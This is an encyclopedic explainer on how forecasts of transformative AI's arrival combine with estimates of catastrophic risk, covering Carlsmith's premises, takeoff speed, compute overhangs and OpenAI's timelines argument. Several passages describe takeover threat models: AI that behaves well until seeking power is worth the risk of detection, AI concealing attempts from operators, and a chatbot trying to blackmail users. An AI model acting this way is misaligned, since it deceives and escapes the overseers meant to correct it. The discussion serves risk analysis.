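# AI Timelines and AI Risk: How Views on When Transformative AI Arrives Combine with Views on Its Danger

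## What timelines and risk estimates measure

An *AI timeline* is a forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level of capability or impact. An *AI risk estimate* is a probability that the development of advanced AI ends in catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Both are mostly informed judgement, since there are no earlier cases to count. They are often discussed together in public debate because many of the people who say that AI is coming soon also say that it is dangerous. But they are separate quantities, and whether a change in one should change the other depends on what each measures.

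### Milestones, timelines and takeoff

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a particular milestone, and forecasters use several milestones. *Transformative AI* is AI whose effect on the world is at least comparable to that of the industrial revolution. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do, and *superintelligence* is AI far more capable than humans in practically every intellectual domain. Because transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its abilities, it can arrive at a different time from the other two. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra has pointed out that machines that only complement human workers could transform the world without being AGI.

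Forecasts depend a good deal on how the question is worded. In the winter of 2022–23 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs long-range forecasting studies, surveyed 78 superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Rose Hadshar, in a write-up with the Institute, reports that they gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070 and transformative AI a 3.8% chance. Transformative AI got the lower probability because the Institute defined it by growth, requiring a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by more than 15%. On Cotra's reading, transformative AI is a lower bar than AGI and so should be more likely. Around thirty of the same superforecasters also gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050, which is higher than the 13% for AGI by 2070 even though the date is earlier.

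A timeline is a probability distribution over dates. The single year that people quote is usually its median, the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not, which leaves out the distribution's shape and spread. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a prominent believer in early arrival. Kokotajlo's distribution for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord himself forecasts transformative AI, by which he means AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned (if its goals conflicted with human ones) and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.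 His median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. The medians are eight years apart, but the two distributions overlap heavily.

*Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI goes from about human level to far beyond it. This is separate from when AI reaches human level. Someone could expect human-level AI in 2045 and superintelligence a few months later, or human-level AI in 2028 followed by decades of gradual improvement. *AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) forecasts both the date when AI fully automates coding and the date of superintelligence, and the gap between them is one measure of takeoff speed. With Kokotajlo's settings, the gap is 1 year. Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, found that it grew to 1.75 years when he substituted his own estimate of how fast AIs improve at research taste, which is roughly the ability to choose promising experiments,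 and left the other settings unchanged.

### What a risk figure leaves open

Suppose someone puts the risk from AI at 10%. To make that number comparable with other estimates, they must specify which outcome counts, by what deadline, under which assumptions, and whether the number accounts for society's response.

Extinction, existential catastrophe and *AI takeover* (AI systems gaining lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes) are different outcomes. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith estimates the chance of existential catastrophe, which he defines loosely as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to humanity. He thinks a permanent loss of power to AI would very probably qualify, even if people survived. But he counts only catastrophes that come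 from AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended, so his estimate excludes an AI-assisted human dictatorship. Two people could agree on how likely every scenario is and still report different risks because only one of them includes misuse.

A risk estimate may have a deadline, such as 2070 or 2100, or none. AI cannot cause a catastrophe before it exists, so any estimate with a deadline depends partly on when the forecaster expects AI to arrive.

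Risk estimates also differ in what they assume. *Overall risk* (or unconditional risk) is the probability of catastrophe across all possible dates, policies and courses of development, weighted by their probability. *Conditional risk* assumes something, such as arrival before 2030 or a particular policy. Timelines also depend on conditions, which forecasters can lose track of. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that they had been unclear about whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Their supplementary materials implied that the dates did, while some of the team explicitly assumed the opposite. They now forecast what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Multiplying such a timeline by a risk estimate that assumes governments will step in would combine inconsistent assumptions.

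People seldom say whether their risk estimates forecast what will happen or what would happen if society didn't react. Carlsmith is forecasting what will happen. He expects serious failures to lead to recalls, regulation and perhaps international agreements, and he points out that nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in countries such as the US. He also describes ways in which correction could fail. Capabilities might grow too quickly for anyone to learn from early accidents. Safer systems might cost more and lose out to riskier ones, and misaligned systems might behave well until openly seeking power was worth the risk of detection. His estimate accounts for all of this, so it should be lower than one that assumes no reaction.

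### The sum that joins date and danger

To combine a timeline with a view of the danger, divide the future into periods and add up:

**Overall risk = Σ P(arrival in period *t*) × P(catastrophe | arrival in period *t*)**

Σ means a sum over all the periods, and the bar means "given". The first factor in each term comes from the timeline, and the second is the conditional risk for that period. Futures in which the technology never arrives add nothing to the sum. A forecaster may use the same conditional risk throughout or a different one for each period. Both factors must refer to the same milestone, so a risk given superintelligence should not be multiplied by a probability of AGI arriving. Computing the sum requires the whole distribution of arrival dates, not just the median year.

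With a deadline, the sum includes only arrivals before the deadline and catastrophes that have happened by then. Suppose two forecasters, one with an early timeline and one with a late timeline, are both sure that AI will arrive eventually and think it carries a 20% risk of catastrophe whenever it does. For simplicity, any catastrophe in this example happens immediately after AI arrives.

| Deadline | Early timeline: chance of arrival | Early timeline: risk by deadline | Late timeline: chance of arrival | Late timeline: risk by deadline |
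| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2035 | 50% | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| 2060 | 80% | 16% | 30% | 6% |
| 2100 | 95% | 19% | 60% | 12% |
| None | 100% | 20% | 100% | 20% |

One forecaster puts the risk by 2100 at 19% and the other at 12%, though they consider AI equally dangerous. The seven-point difference comes entirely from the chance that AI arrives after 2100, which the question leaves out. The relative difference is larger with a nearer deadline. For risk by 2035, the first forecaster's estimate is five times the second's. So if a survey asks about catastrophe before a fixed date and finds that people with early timelines report more risk, some of that correlation comes from the deadline itself. It could appear even if nobody believed that early AI was more dangerous than late AI.

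The delay between the arrival of transformative AI and a catastrophe further lowers a risk estimate that has a deadline. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland describes the scenario's darker ending, in which AI systems reach superintelligence in 2027 but kill almost everyone only in 2030, once they are confident they can survive without people. A three-year delay makes little difference if the deadline is 2100, but a loss of control that took several decades to play out would push the catastrophe past 2100 in many of the cases where AI arrives later.

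### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report is a good historical example because it keeps the timeline as a separate factor. It considers APS systems, his term for AI that outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as science, engineering or political strategy; makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives; and understands well enough what gaining power over people would let it do. His argument has six premises, all with a deadline of 2070, and each probability is conditional on the premises before it. The last column gives the running product of his probabilities.

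| Premise | Probability | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| APS systems become possible and financially feasible to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building systems that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
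| This scales to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that break one of the premises. The last three rows show that the estimate also depends heavily on which outcome is being estimated. If a trillion dollars of damage from power-seeking AI counts as catastrophe, the same beliefs give 13.5%.

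Carlsmith's first premise is the timeline. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which maps his premises onto its own, lists it under "Preconditions: Timelines". Dividing his overall risk estimate of 5.1% by the 65% he gives this premise yields a risk of about 8% given that APS systems become feasible by 2070. He regards anything below about 10% for this premise as weirdly confident. If two readers accepted all his other numbers, but one gave this premise 10% and the other 100%, their overall risk estimates would be 0.8% and 7.9%, a tenfold difference due only to the timeline.

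The 8% somewhat understates the risk from building such systems, because it still factors in the chance that nobody has much reason to build them. Dividing out the incentives premise as well raises the estimate to nearly 10%. Both figures cover only catastrophes that happen by the deadline, so they exclude a catastrophe in 2075 caused by a system built in 2068. Carlsmith notes that a later date, or conditioning on the development of sufficiently advanced systems, would raise his numbers.

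Carlsmith asks readers to treat the numbers as tentative. Using low-end and high-end values for the premises moved the result between about 1% and 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. Rohin Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter, put his own probabilities into the same argument without looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, then revised it to something like 4%, and attributed the remaining gap mainly to his greater optimism about remedies. Lifland objects to the argument's structure. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* he argues that a chain of steps that must all occur for things to go wrong may bias readers toward low answers, and that one could instead ask what it takes to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The objection has some force, though a single overall estimate can equally hide its assumptions.

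In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Shorter timelines alone could not explain the increase if the other premises kept their original probabilities, because raising the first premise to 100% brings the product only to 7.9%. At least part of the increase had to come from a higher risk given arrival, or from scenarios not covered by the six premises.

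### Timelines in 2026

Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive still differ by decades. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, found that every group of experts had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the average expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years, according to a chart that Ord reproduces. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave medians of mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland) for an automated coder, meaning AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August Lifland and colleagues reported slightly shorter timelines. A reader commenting on that update put Kokotajlo's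 median for AI at the level of top experts less than two and a half years away, and Lifland replied without disputing it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median date for AGI is 2050 among the expert panel and 2047 among superforecasters. These dates are conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 is the median date if that happens. Including the other 20%, the chance of AGI is very roughly 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median falls somewhere between those years. Kokotajlo's date is earlier even though his skill threshold is higher. He is forecasting AI that matches the very best experts, while the Institute asks for AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Some of the gap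 may arise because the Institute also requires a commercial product that costs no more than five times the equivalent human labour, and because the AI Futures dates assume that only technical difficulty slows AI down.

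## Arguments that an earlier arrival is more dangerous, or safer

Deadlines aside, the date of arrival affects overall risk only if the conditional risk changes over time. Some people expect AI to be more dangerous in 2029 than in 2049 because nobody would be ready for it. Others think 2049 would be more dangerous because there would be more hardware for AI to run on and more developers racing each other.

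### Less time to prepare

The most common argument that an earlier arrival is more dangerous is that it leaves researchers fewer years to solve *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, illustrates this with forecasts from Metaculus. In 2022, forecasters there expected superintelligence in about 2043, which left about twenty years for alignment research. By early 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, they expected it in 2031, which left eight. Alexander suspects that the forecasters overreacted, but his complaint doesn't depend on the exact dates. He argues that a company can leave researchers less time even if its chatbot harms nobody, because the advances behind the chatbot also bring dangerous systems closer.

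How much useful alignment research an earlier arrival would prevent depends on when that research happens. Alexander notes that alignment researchers who studied industrial robot arms in the 1970s wouldn't have learned anything useful. If the last four years before superintelligence produce three-quarters of all the useful work, cutting the wait from twenty years to eight loses at most a quarter of it, because those four years happen either way. If every year counts equally and the field stays the same size, the same cut loses 60%.

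An earlier arrival also gives governments less time to prepare. Laws have to be drafted, approved and enforced, and international agreements can take longer still. This argument assumes that governments would use extra years to prepare for AI that doesn't exist yet. Hadshar and Lintz (2023), in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, point out that regulation often responds to a technology rather than anticipating it, so an extra decade before the technology arrives may not produce much regulation. Institutions can also get worse. If relations between the US and China deteriorate, an agreement that was possible in 2028 may no longer be possible in 2040.

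A shorter run-up may also contain fewer warning incidents, meaning failures that frighten people without doing irreversible harm. Alexander's example of a failed warning is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which tried to blackmail users in early 2023 but mostly made people laugh. He imagines a stronger system murdering a few people with a drone, after which governments and AI companies might act. It would be much better for this to happen five years before anyone builds a misaligned superintelligence than five months before. This argument depends on the gap between the first frightening incident and the first catastrophic system, which could be short even if both come in the 2050s. Alexander describes the argument as one that people use for going faster now, in the hope of lengthening the gap.

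Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone by default, doubts that the warnings would come or that anyone would heed them. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript that includes his discussion with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, he argues that an AI able to hide only 95% of what it was doing would wait, while one able to hide everything would strike, so operators might never catch an AI in a partly hidden attempt. He also cites Covid, which alarmed everybody without making the US drug regulator work faster. If he is right, extra years of weaker AI would add less safety than people who expect useful warnings think.

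The remaining argument on this side is that an early takeoff would be fast. Once AI can do the work of AI researchers, it can improve the algorithms it runs on. Better algorithms let the same chips do more research, without new chip factories. Suppose each doubling of cumulative research effort yields *r* doublings of software efficiency. With the hardware fixed, doubling efficiency doubles the rate of research. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of efficiency arrives sooner than the last, until the software nears its limits. If *r* is below 1, the doublings slow down, and rapid progress requires more chips.

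The link to the date is indirect. If AI arrives soon, human researchers will have had less time to find efficient algorithms, so there may be more left for AI to find. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats these undiscovered software improvements as the largest source of progress available to a takeoff, and the one it uses up fastest. But the date doesn't determine *r*. Research also needs chips for experiments, and an early takeoff would probably start with fewer of them.

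### Why an early arrival might be safer

A *compute overhang* is a stock of computing hardware larger than current AI methods use. It matters because a new method could suddenly use the whole stock. If the computing that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, the same budget buys 16 times as much after ten years. Suppose someone discovers how to build AGI at the end of those ten years, having made no progress along the way. They could immediately train a far larger system or run 16 times as many copies.

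Alexander argues that a smaller overhang would help by slowing AI's improvement. He supposes that people can probably cope with an AI of IQ 200 but perhaps not with one of IQ 1000, so they want as long as possible between the two. If researchers have already found most of the efficient algorithms, progress comes from buying more computers, which is slow and easy to see. A company that has just spent $100 million on computers needs a while to raise $1 billion, and people would probably notice a rogue AI placing an order that large. If many algorithmic improvements remain undiscovered, the IQ 200 system may find them itself and improve without anyone noticing.

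Early arrival might also mean fewer developers. When Hadshar and Lintz wrote in 2023, the handful of leading laboratories were all Western, and most acknowledged that AI could be dangerous. A small group of cautious companies might agree to slow down at a critical moment. Over time, commercial rewards would draw in others, barriers to entry might fall, and employees would leave to found rivals. AI development also now needs so much computing power that outsiders can see who is doing it, but that might change.

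But racing ahead can create rivals. Alexander writes that DeepMind thought it was establishing a lead when it started out, but OpenAI caught up. Within months of OpenAI's language models, at least Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable ones, and small start-ups soon matched its image generator. So the number of developers depends partly on how hard the leaders push, not just on how much time has passed. The argument is also weaker now than it was in 2023, because the small field of developers it relied on was expected to be temporary.

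A commenter on Hadshar and Lintz's essay adds that an early AI would enter a society less dependent on AI, without robots in every home and in the military, so it would have less to take control of. This advantage does come from arriving early, provided that people would keep installing such systems during a longer wait.

The last argument on this side concerns how developers train AI. Hadshar and Lintz quote Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, who writes that a few years earlier AGI seemed likely to come from *reinforcement learning*, which trains a system by rewarding results. Developers would have trained agents from scratch to maximise simple scores in games, and the agents would have known little about human values. A language model instead learns a great deal about human preferences from its training text, and it doesn't start out pursuing goals of its own.

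This makes early arrival safer only if AGI that comes soon is built mainly from human text and AGI that comes later is harder to align. Neither condition is guaranteed. Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning, and the more they rely on it for long tasks, the more the models may resemble the agents Leike was worried about. AGI built with a later method could also be easier to align, particularly if researchers spent the extra years looking for such a method.

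### OpenAI's four combinations

*Planning for AGI and beyond*, a February 2023 statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, combines several of these arguments. Altman considers short and long timelines with slow and fast takeoff, and says many at OpenAI think short timelines with slow takeoff are the safest of the four combinations. He reasons that short timelines seem to make coordination easier and leave less of a compute overhang, which makes a slow takeoff more likely. A slow takeoff then gives people time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt.

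This looks odd at first. Long timelines with an equally slow takeoff would give the world just as long during takeoff and more time before it. Hadshar and Lintz accept that this combination would be better if anyone could choose it. The case for short timelines is that waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely. They lay out what they take to be the strongest version of the argument, though neither of them fully believes it and neither worked at OpenAI:

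1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast one with sudden jumps.
2. A slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if timelines are short.
3. Time during takeoff is worth more than time before it.
4. It is possible to get through short timelines and a slow takeoff safely.

Continuity matters in the first step because developers hope to use each generation of AI to help align the next, for example GPT-5 to align GPT-6. That works less well if the new system is far more capable than the one helping to align it. The reasons for the second step are the overhang and the small number of developers.

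The third step carries most of the weight. Even if short timelines do bring a slower takeoff, the years lost beforehand might matter more than the years gained. Hadshar and Lintz reply that during a slow takeoff researchers could experiment on very powerful systems, legislators would have real products to respond to, and ordinary people could learn how to use AI and guard against it. The trade can be written as a condition. Moving faster now is worth it if

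**years gained during takeoff × *v* > years lost before takeoff**

where *v* is how many times more valuable a year during takeoff is than a year before it. If going faster loses four years and gains one, *v* has to be above 4.

Two readers of the essay offer guesses for the values in this condition, neither based on measurement. One thinks that algorithms contribute about as much to progress as hardware does, so a pause would gain six months now and lose three months later. The pause would then break even when *v* is 2. The other reader thinks that time during takeoff is ten times as valuable for alignment research as time now. If both are right, the pause would lose five times as much as it gains.

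Alexander's conversations with alignment researchers suggest a lower *v*. They told him that they already had plenty of work to do on existing models and would prefer to understand those before the next generation came out. One said that the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on. This suggests that *v* falls as present systems become more useful to study, so giving up time makes less sense as takeoff approaches.

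He also doubts that OpenAI was following its own argument. A company that wanted society to adapt gradually would release one system, wait until people had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could, and then release the next. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch the Bing chatbot in February 2023 and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. The benefit of going fast also comes only at the end, and it depends on companies using their lead for safety work when they could use it for profitable products, and on governments responding sensibly to a crisis. If either fails, the world loses the earlier years and gets no benefit in return.

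Hadshar and Lintz say they understand the fourth step least. Their version relies on tests that reveal dangerous capabilities in time for the leading companies to slow down together, and on AI assistants that do alignment research while they are still too weak to be dangerous. It assumes that people can judge such research more easily than do it. A reader objects that people lose the ability to evaluate an AI once it is smarter than they are.

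Another commenter complains that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, since its speed depends mostly on the technology. What a company can choose is whether to accelerate. A reply works through that choice with two possible worlds:

| | Chance of survival if companies accelerate | Chance of survival if they don't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast takeoff is possible and alignment is hard | 0% | 1% |
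| Overhangs matter and alignment is merely tricky | 50% | 5% |
| Average, if the two worlds are equally likely | 25% | 3% |

With these numbers, acceleration is the better choice unless the hard world is about 98% likely. But that result comes almost entirely from the jump from 5% to 50%, which the commenter assumes. Someone who thinks acceleration would lower the chance of survival in both worlds would reach the opposite conclusion by the same method.

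### Whether haste reduces the overhang

Whether a later arrival creates a hardware overhang depends on what causes the delay. If AI takes twenty more years because it is a hard problem that researchers work on throughout, they will use new hardware as it appears, and a large unused stock need not build up. If governments stop AI research for twenty years while chip makers carry on, the overhang would grow the whole time. Hadshar and Lintz argue that a moratorium on large training runs would add directly to the overhang. A moratorium that also stopped chip production would delay AI without this buildup.

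There can also be an overhang if AI arrives early. If AGI needs only a modest amount of computing, most of the world's chips will be doing something else when it arrives, and developers can switch them over. They can also buy more, because they won't yet have reached their spending limit. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* comes to a similar conclusion. If investment is already at its maximum before takeoff, as it might be with long timelines, earlier investment doesn't change takeoff's top speed. If investment still has room to grow, as with short timelines, scaling it up makes takeoff significantly faster. On that model, Altman's reason for preferring short timelines would instead favor long ones.

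Spending by the large technology companies supports the objection. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts the four companies' planned capital spending 77% above the previous year's $410 billion. Not all of that money buys AI hardware, but even the full amount is less than 1% of world output, so investors could pay for much more if AGI came next year and looked profitable.

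OpenAI's plans are hard to reconcile with a worry about overhangs. If the danger is a large stock of hardware that a better algorithm could exploit, a company that wanted a slow takeoff would have reason not to expand chip production. A year after the February 2023 statement, Altman was reportedly seeking as much as $7 trillion to expand it. Those plans were largely aspirational, but during 2025 OpenAI secured computing deals worth up to $1.5 trillion, by one critic's count. These deals are commitments rather than chips already running, and the total will depend on which go ahead.

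One defence of the investment is that chips put straight into training and running AI aren't idle, and developers who scale up steadily can learn about problems as they go. Designers also build AI chips for particular kinds of network, so a radically different algorithm might not run well on them. But chips that answer customers' questions today could be redirected tomorrow to run an automated researcher, if the researcher is an improved version of the same kind of model. The defence is strongest if AGI needs so much computing that the entire stock of chips is barely enough.

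The same dispute arises over software. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (Conjecture, 2023) quotes Christiano's argument that holding back a useful training technique leads people to underestimate AI, so progress is slower now and more abrupt later. Conjecture, an AI safety company, replies that closing such an overhang is the same as making AI more capable. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, was known for a few years mainly to a small circle around the game *AI Dungeon*. Once it became public, laboratories trained models to do it. Conjecture thinks the delay was valuable, and that a small advance made early can bring catastrophe much closer because progress compounds.

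A critic in the comments shows that the compounding part of the argument fails. If capability *C* grows exponentially, so that d*C*/d*t* = *kC*, then an advance that doubles *C* today brings every later threshold closer by one doubling time, which is exactly how long everyone else would have taken to make the same advance. The same is true whenever the rate of growth depends only on the current level of capability. An advance that would have taken the field two months therefore brings AGI two months closer, or less if AGI also depends on chips whose arrival the advance doesn't speed up.

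So the size of the overhang doesn't settle whether closing it helps. Another commenter describes two extremes. If an overhang is the only thing keeping the world from AGI, closing it is plainly bad. If somebody will certainly close it before AGI, and closing it early attracts no extra money or talent, closing it early moves progress to a safer time without changing when AGI arrives. Most real cases are somewhere in between. ChatGPT doesn't fit the second extreme well, given how many companies followed it.

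### Does a slow takeoff come sooner?

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues that timelines and takeoff speed are connected, whereas OpenAI's four combinations treat them as independent. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. He expects this because a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make. He argues that somebody will therefore build a slightly worse AGI before anyone builds AGI itself, and that it will be useful enough to transform the world. Slow takeoff in this sense means that AI has a large effect *sooner*, before superintelligence exists.

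A slow takeoff can also bring AGI forward. Weaker AI that earns a lot of money attracts investment, and if it can write code or design experiments, it speeds up AI research directly. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that the name hides this. "Slow" here means that progress is smooth, and smooth progress may well reach AGI earlier than progress that starts late and then rises sharply.

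Yudkowsky objects that slow takeoff brings AI's effects sooner only relative to the date at which superintelligence becomes possible, and that this date depends on how intelligence scales, which he and Christiano disagree about. In 2021, when he was writing, people who expected a slow takeoff usually expected the large effects later than he did. He mainly expected the economy to grow at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. He also denies that nearly-AGI would have nearly the impact of AGI. He argues that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "technology" but nowhere near 10% of the human impact on the environment. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers will be building AI to be useful at every stage.

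Even someone who agrees with Christiano about smooth progress might expect early arrival and fast takeoff to go together, since both may depend on how hard AGI is to build. If AGI needs only a little more computing or a few more ideas than present systems have, it will arrive soon, and the time between AI that can do a fifth of people's intellectual work and AI that can do all of it will be short. If it needs vastly more, both periods will be long.

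The two arguments are compatible. These invented numbers show how:

| | Abrupt takeoff | Gradual takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI is fairly easy to build | Takeoff lasts 1 year, AGI in 2033 | Takeoff lasts 3 years, AGI in 2030 |
| AGI is very hard to build | Takeoff lasts 4 years, AGI in 2048 | Takeoff lasts 10 years, AGI in 2039 |

Within each row, AGI arrives sooner when takeoff is more gradual, as Christiano argues, but within each column, it arrives sooner when takeoff is faster. The conclusion someone should draw from short timelines therefore depends on what they were unsure of. Most disagreement about dates seems to be about difficulty, so evidence that AGI is close should usually make people expect a faster takeoff.

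An early date also leaves little time for a slow takeoff. If the first one-year doubling of world output happens in 2030, a slow takeoff would require output to double between the start of 2026 and the end of 2029. With 3% growth in 2026, output would have to grow by about 25% in each of the next three years. Anyone who expects an economic explosion by 2030 is therefore in practice expecting a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition. Someone could still expect both AGI by 2030 and a slow takeoff, but only if adoption takes long enough to put both doublings well into the 2030s.

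A comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano himself, calculates the boundary between slow and fast takeoff if AI simply replaces human workers. If human output is 100 and AI output triples every year, then over four years AI output grows from about 1 to 100, and total output grows from about 101 to 200. Any growth in human output is enough to complete the doubling. In the following year AI output reaches 300 and the total reaches 400, which is the first one-year doubling. Takeoff is therefore fast if AI output grows faster than roughly threefold a year.

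The commenter thought that AI output was already growing faster than this, but that AI and people would be more productive together than separately, which slows takeoff. He had raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%. Almost all of that probability was on cases near the boundary between fast and slow, and he gave less than 10% to a sudden leap of the kind Yudkowsky has in mind. If the commenter is Christiano, the best-known proponent of slow takeoff had come to think that a fast takeoff, by his own definition, was almost as likely as a slow one.

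### What changes when only the date changes

An early arrival can be dangerous either because it is early or because the facts that make it early also make it dangerous. To separate these explanations, we can imagine the same technology, just as hard to build and align, arriving ten years later.

| Mechanism | Effect of an earlier arrival | Does it act through the date? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety research | More dangerous | Yes, as far as researchers can make progress without the advanced systems |
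| Laws and institutions | More dangerous, unless institutions are getting worse | Yes, if governments use the time |
| Compute overhang | Safer | Only if hardware grows while the methods that would use it are held back |
| Number of developers | Safer | Partly, since racing also attracts rivals |
| Society's dependence on AI | Safer | Yes, if people install more AI while they wait |
| Warning incidents | Unclear | Mostly no, because the gap before catastrophe matters more than the year |
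| Takeoff driven by software | More dangerous | Mostly no, because it depends on how hard AGI is and how much better software can get |
| Training on human text | Safer | No, because it depends on the method |

A forecaster who learns that AGI is only two years away learns how much time is left to prepare, but also something about how hard AGI is to build and how developers will probably build it. All eight rows therefore bear on the forecaster's estimate of the risk. A government that delays AGI by ten years gains time for research and legislation, but hardware and rivals may accumulate during the delay. The delay doesn't make AGI harder to build, so the government can't count on the slower takeoff that a naturally late arrival would suggest.

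## Late or uncertain arrival with high risk

Someone can expect AGI to arrive late in the century and still think it will probably kill everyone. If AGI is certain to arrive eventually and would be equally dangerous whenever it came, the total risk over all time doesn't depend on the arrival date. A later arrival then gives people more years beforehand, which is worth a lot, but doesn't improve their chances of surviving it.

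If the danger lies in what a superintelligence would do, and nobody knows how to direct one, it makes sense to expect the same conditional risk whenever it arrives. Extra years reduce that risk only if people use them to learn how to direct a superintelligence, or to stop anyone from building one until they can direct it. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and Steven Byrnes all reason roughly like this, though they disagree about when and how AGI will arrive.

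### Benson-Tilsen's long timeline

Benson-Tilsen, an alignment researcher, doubts that AGI is near. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), he argues that people will first build it by combining a number of significant ideas about intelligence, such as search and gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains today's neural networks. He thinks, though not very strongly, that some of these ideas are still missing. Finding them takes original thinkers, and many discoveries depend on earlier ones, so hiring more people speeds up progress only a little.

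He gives AGI a 3–10% chance of arriving within 10 to 15 years of 2023 and a 40–45% chance of arriving in the roughly 45 years after that. His median is about 2075, with a long tail because civilisation might collapse or AGI might be extremely hard to build. He dislikes giving these numbers, which depend partly on things he has no model of, such as how many people will be doing original AI research in fifteen years.

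The researcher Carl Shulman offers one argument for an earlier date. The computing power used for AI has been growing about four times as fast as it did for most of the field's history. If AGI needs some unknown amount of computing, developers are now passing quickly through the possible amounts, so the chance of AGI in any one year is unusually high. Benson-Tilsen accepts this reasoning only if every necessary input is growing, and he thinks original thought about intelligence is growing much more slowly. Many of the new researchers are scaling up or applying existing ideas.

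He grants that language models should shorten timelines somewhat, but he thinks people infer too much from what the models write. If a person talks sensibly about a branch of mathematics, you can infer that they will recognise the same structures in an unfamiliar setting, but you can't infer this about a model trained on an enormous amount of text about the subject. He thinks anyone impressed by the output should also conclude that producing it takes less general intelligence than they had thought.

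He thinks nobody has good reason to believe that any current idea would produce an aligned AGI, and he writes, "If AGI comes, everyone dies." If it comes within five years, he sees no time to change that. If it takes twenty or fifty years, he thinks slower projects might succeed, and he wants people who can't help in the five-year case to work on those.

He also argues that such projects would go unfunded even if everyone predicted the timeline correctly. Suppose funders correctly agree that the next ten years matter most, and each funds the projects at the top of the same list. The twentieth ten-year project may add very little, but it still gets funded before the first thirty-year project, because nobody checks what the funders have left out as a group. Researchers then stop proposing slow projects, and funders continue not to fund them because they see no good ones.

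The slow project he favours most is enhancing human intelligence. If ordinary people can't solve alignment in time but enhanced people could, getting enhanced people a year sooner is almost as good as getting AGI a year later. So he thinks the conditional risk is close to 100% for an early arrival and falls for later ones only if people do the slow work.

Benson-Tilsen restated his doubts in July 2025 in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a discussion with Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. Demski gives about a 50% chance that AI will be rapidly improving itself without limit by 2029. His main evidence is that developers have changed their methods when the old ones were no longer enough. Training on human text alone limits a model to roughly what people can write, so developers added training on human judgements of its answers, and later on problems whose answers a computer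 can check. Demski also thinks AI can become good enough at AI research to speed it up while remaining worse than people at many things. Benson-Tilsen asks what justifies inferring success on new tasks from success on familiar ones, and says he can't get people with short timelines to spell it out.

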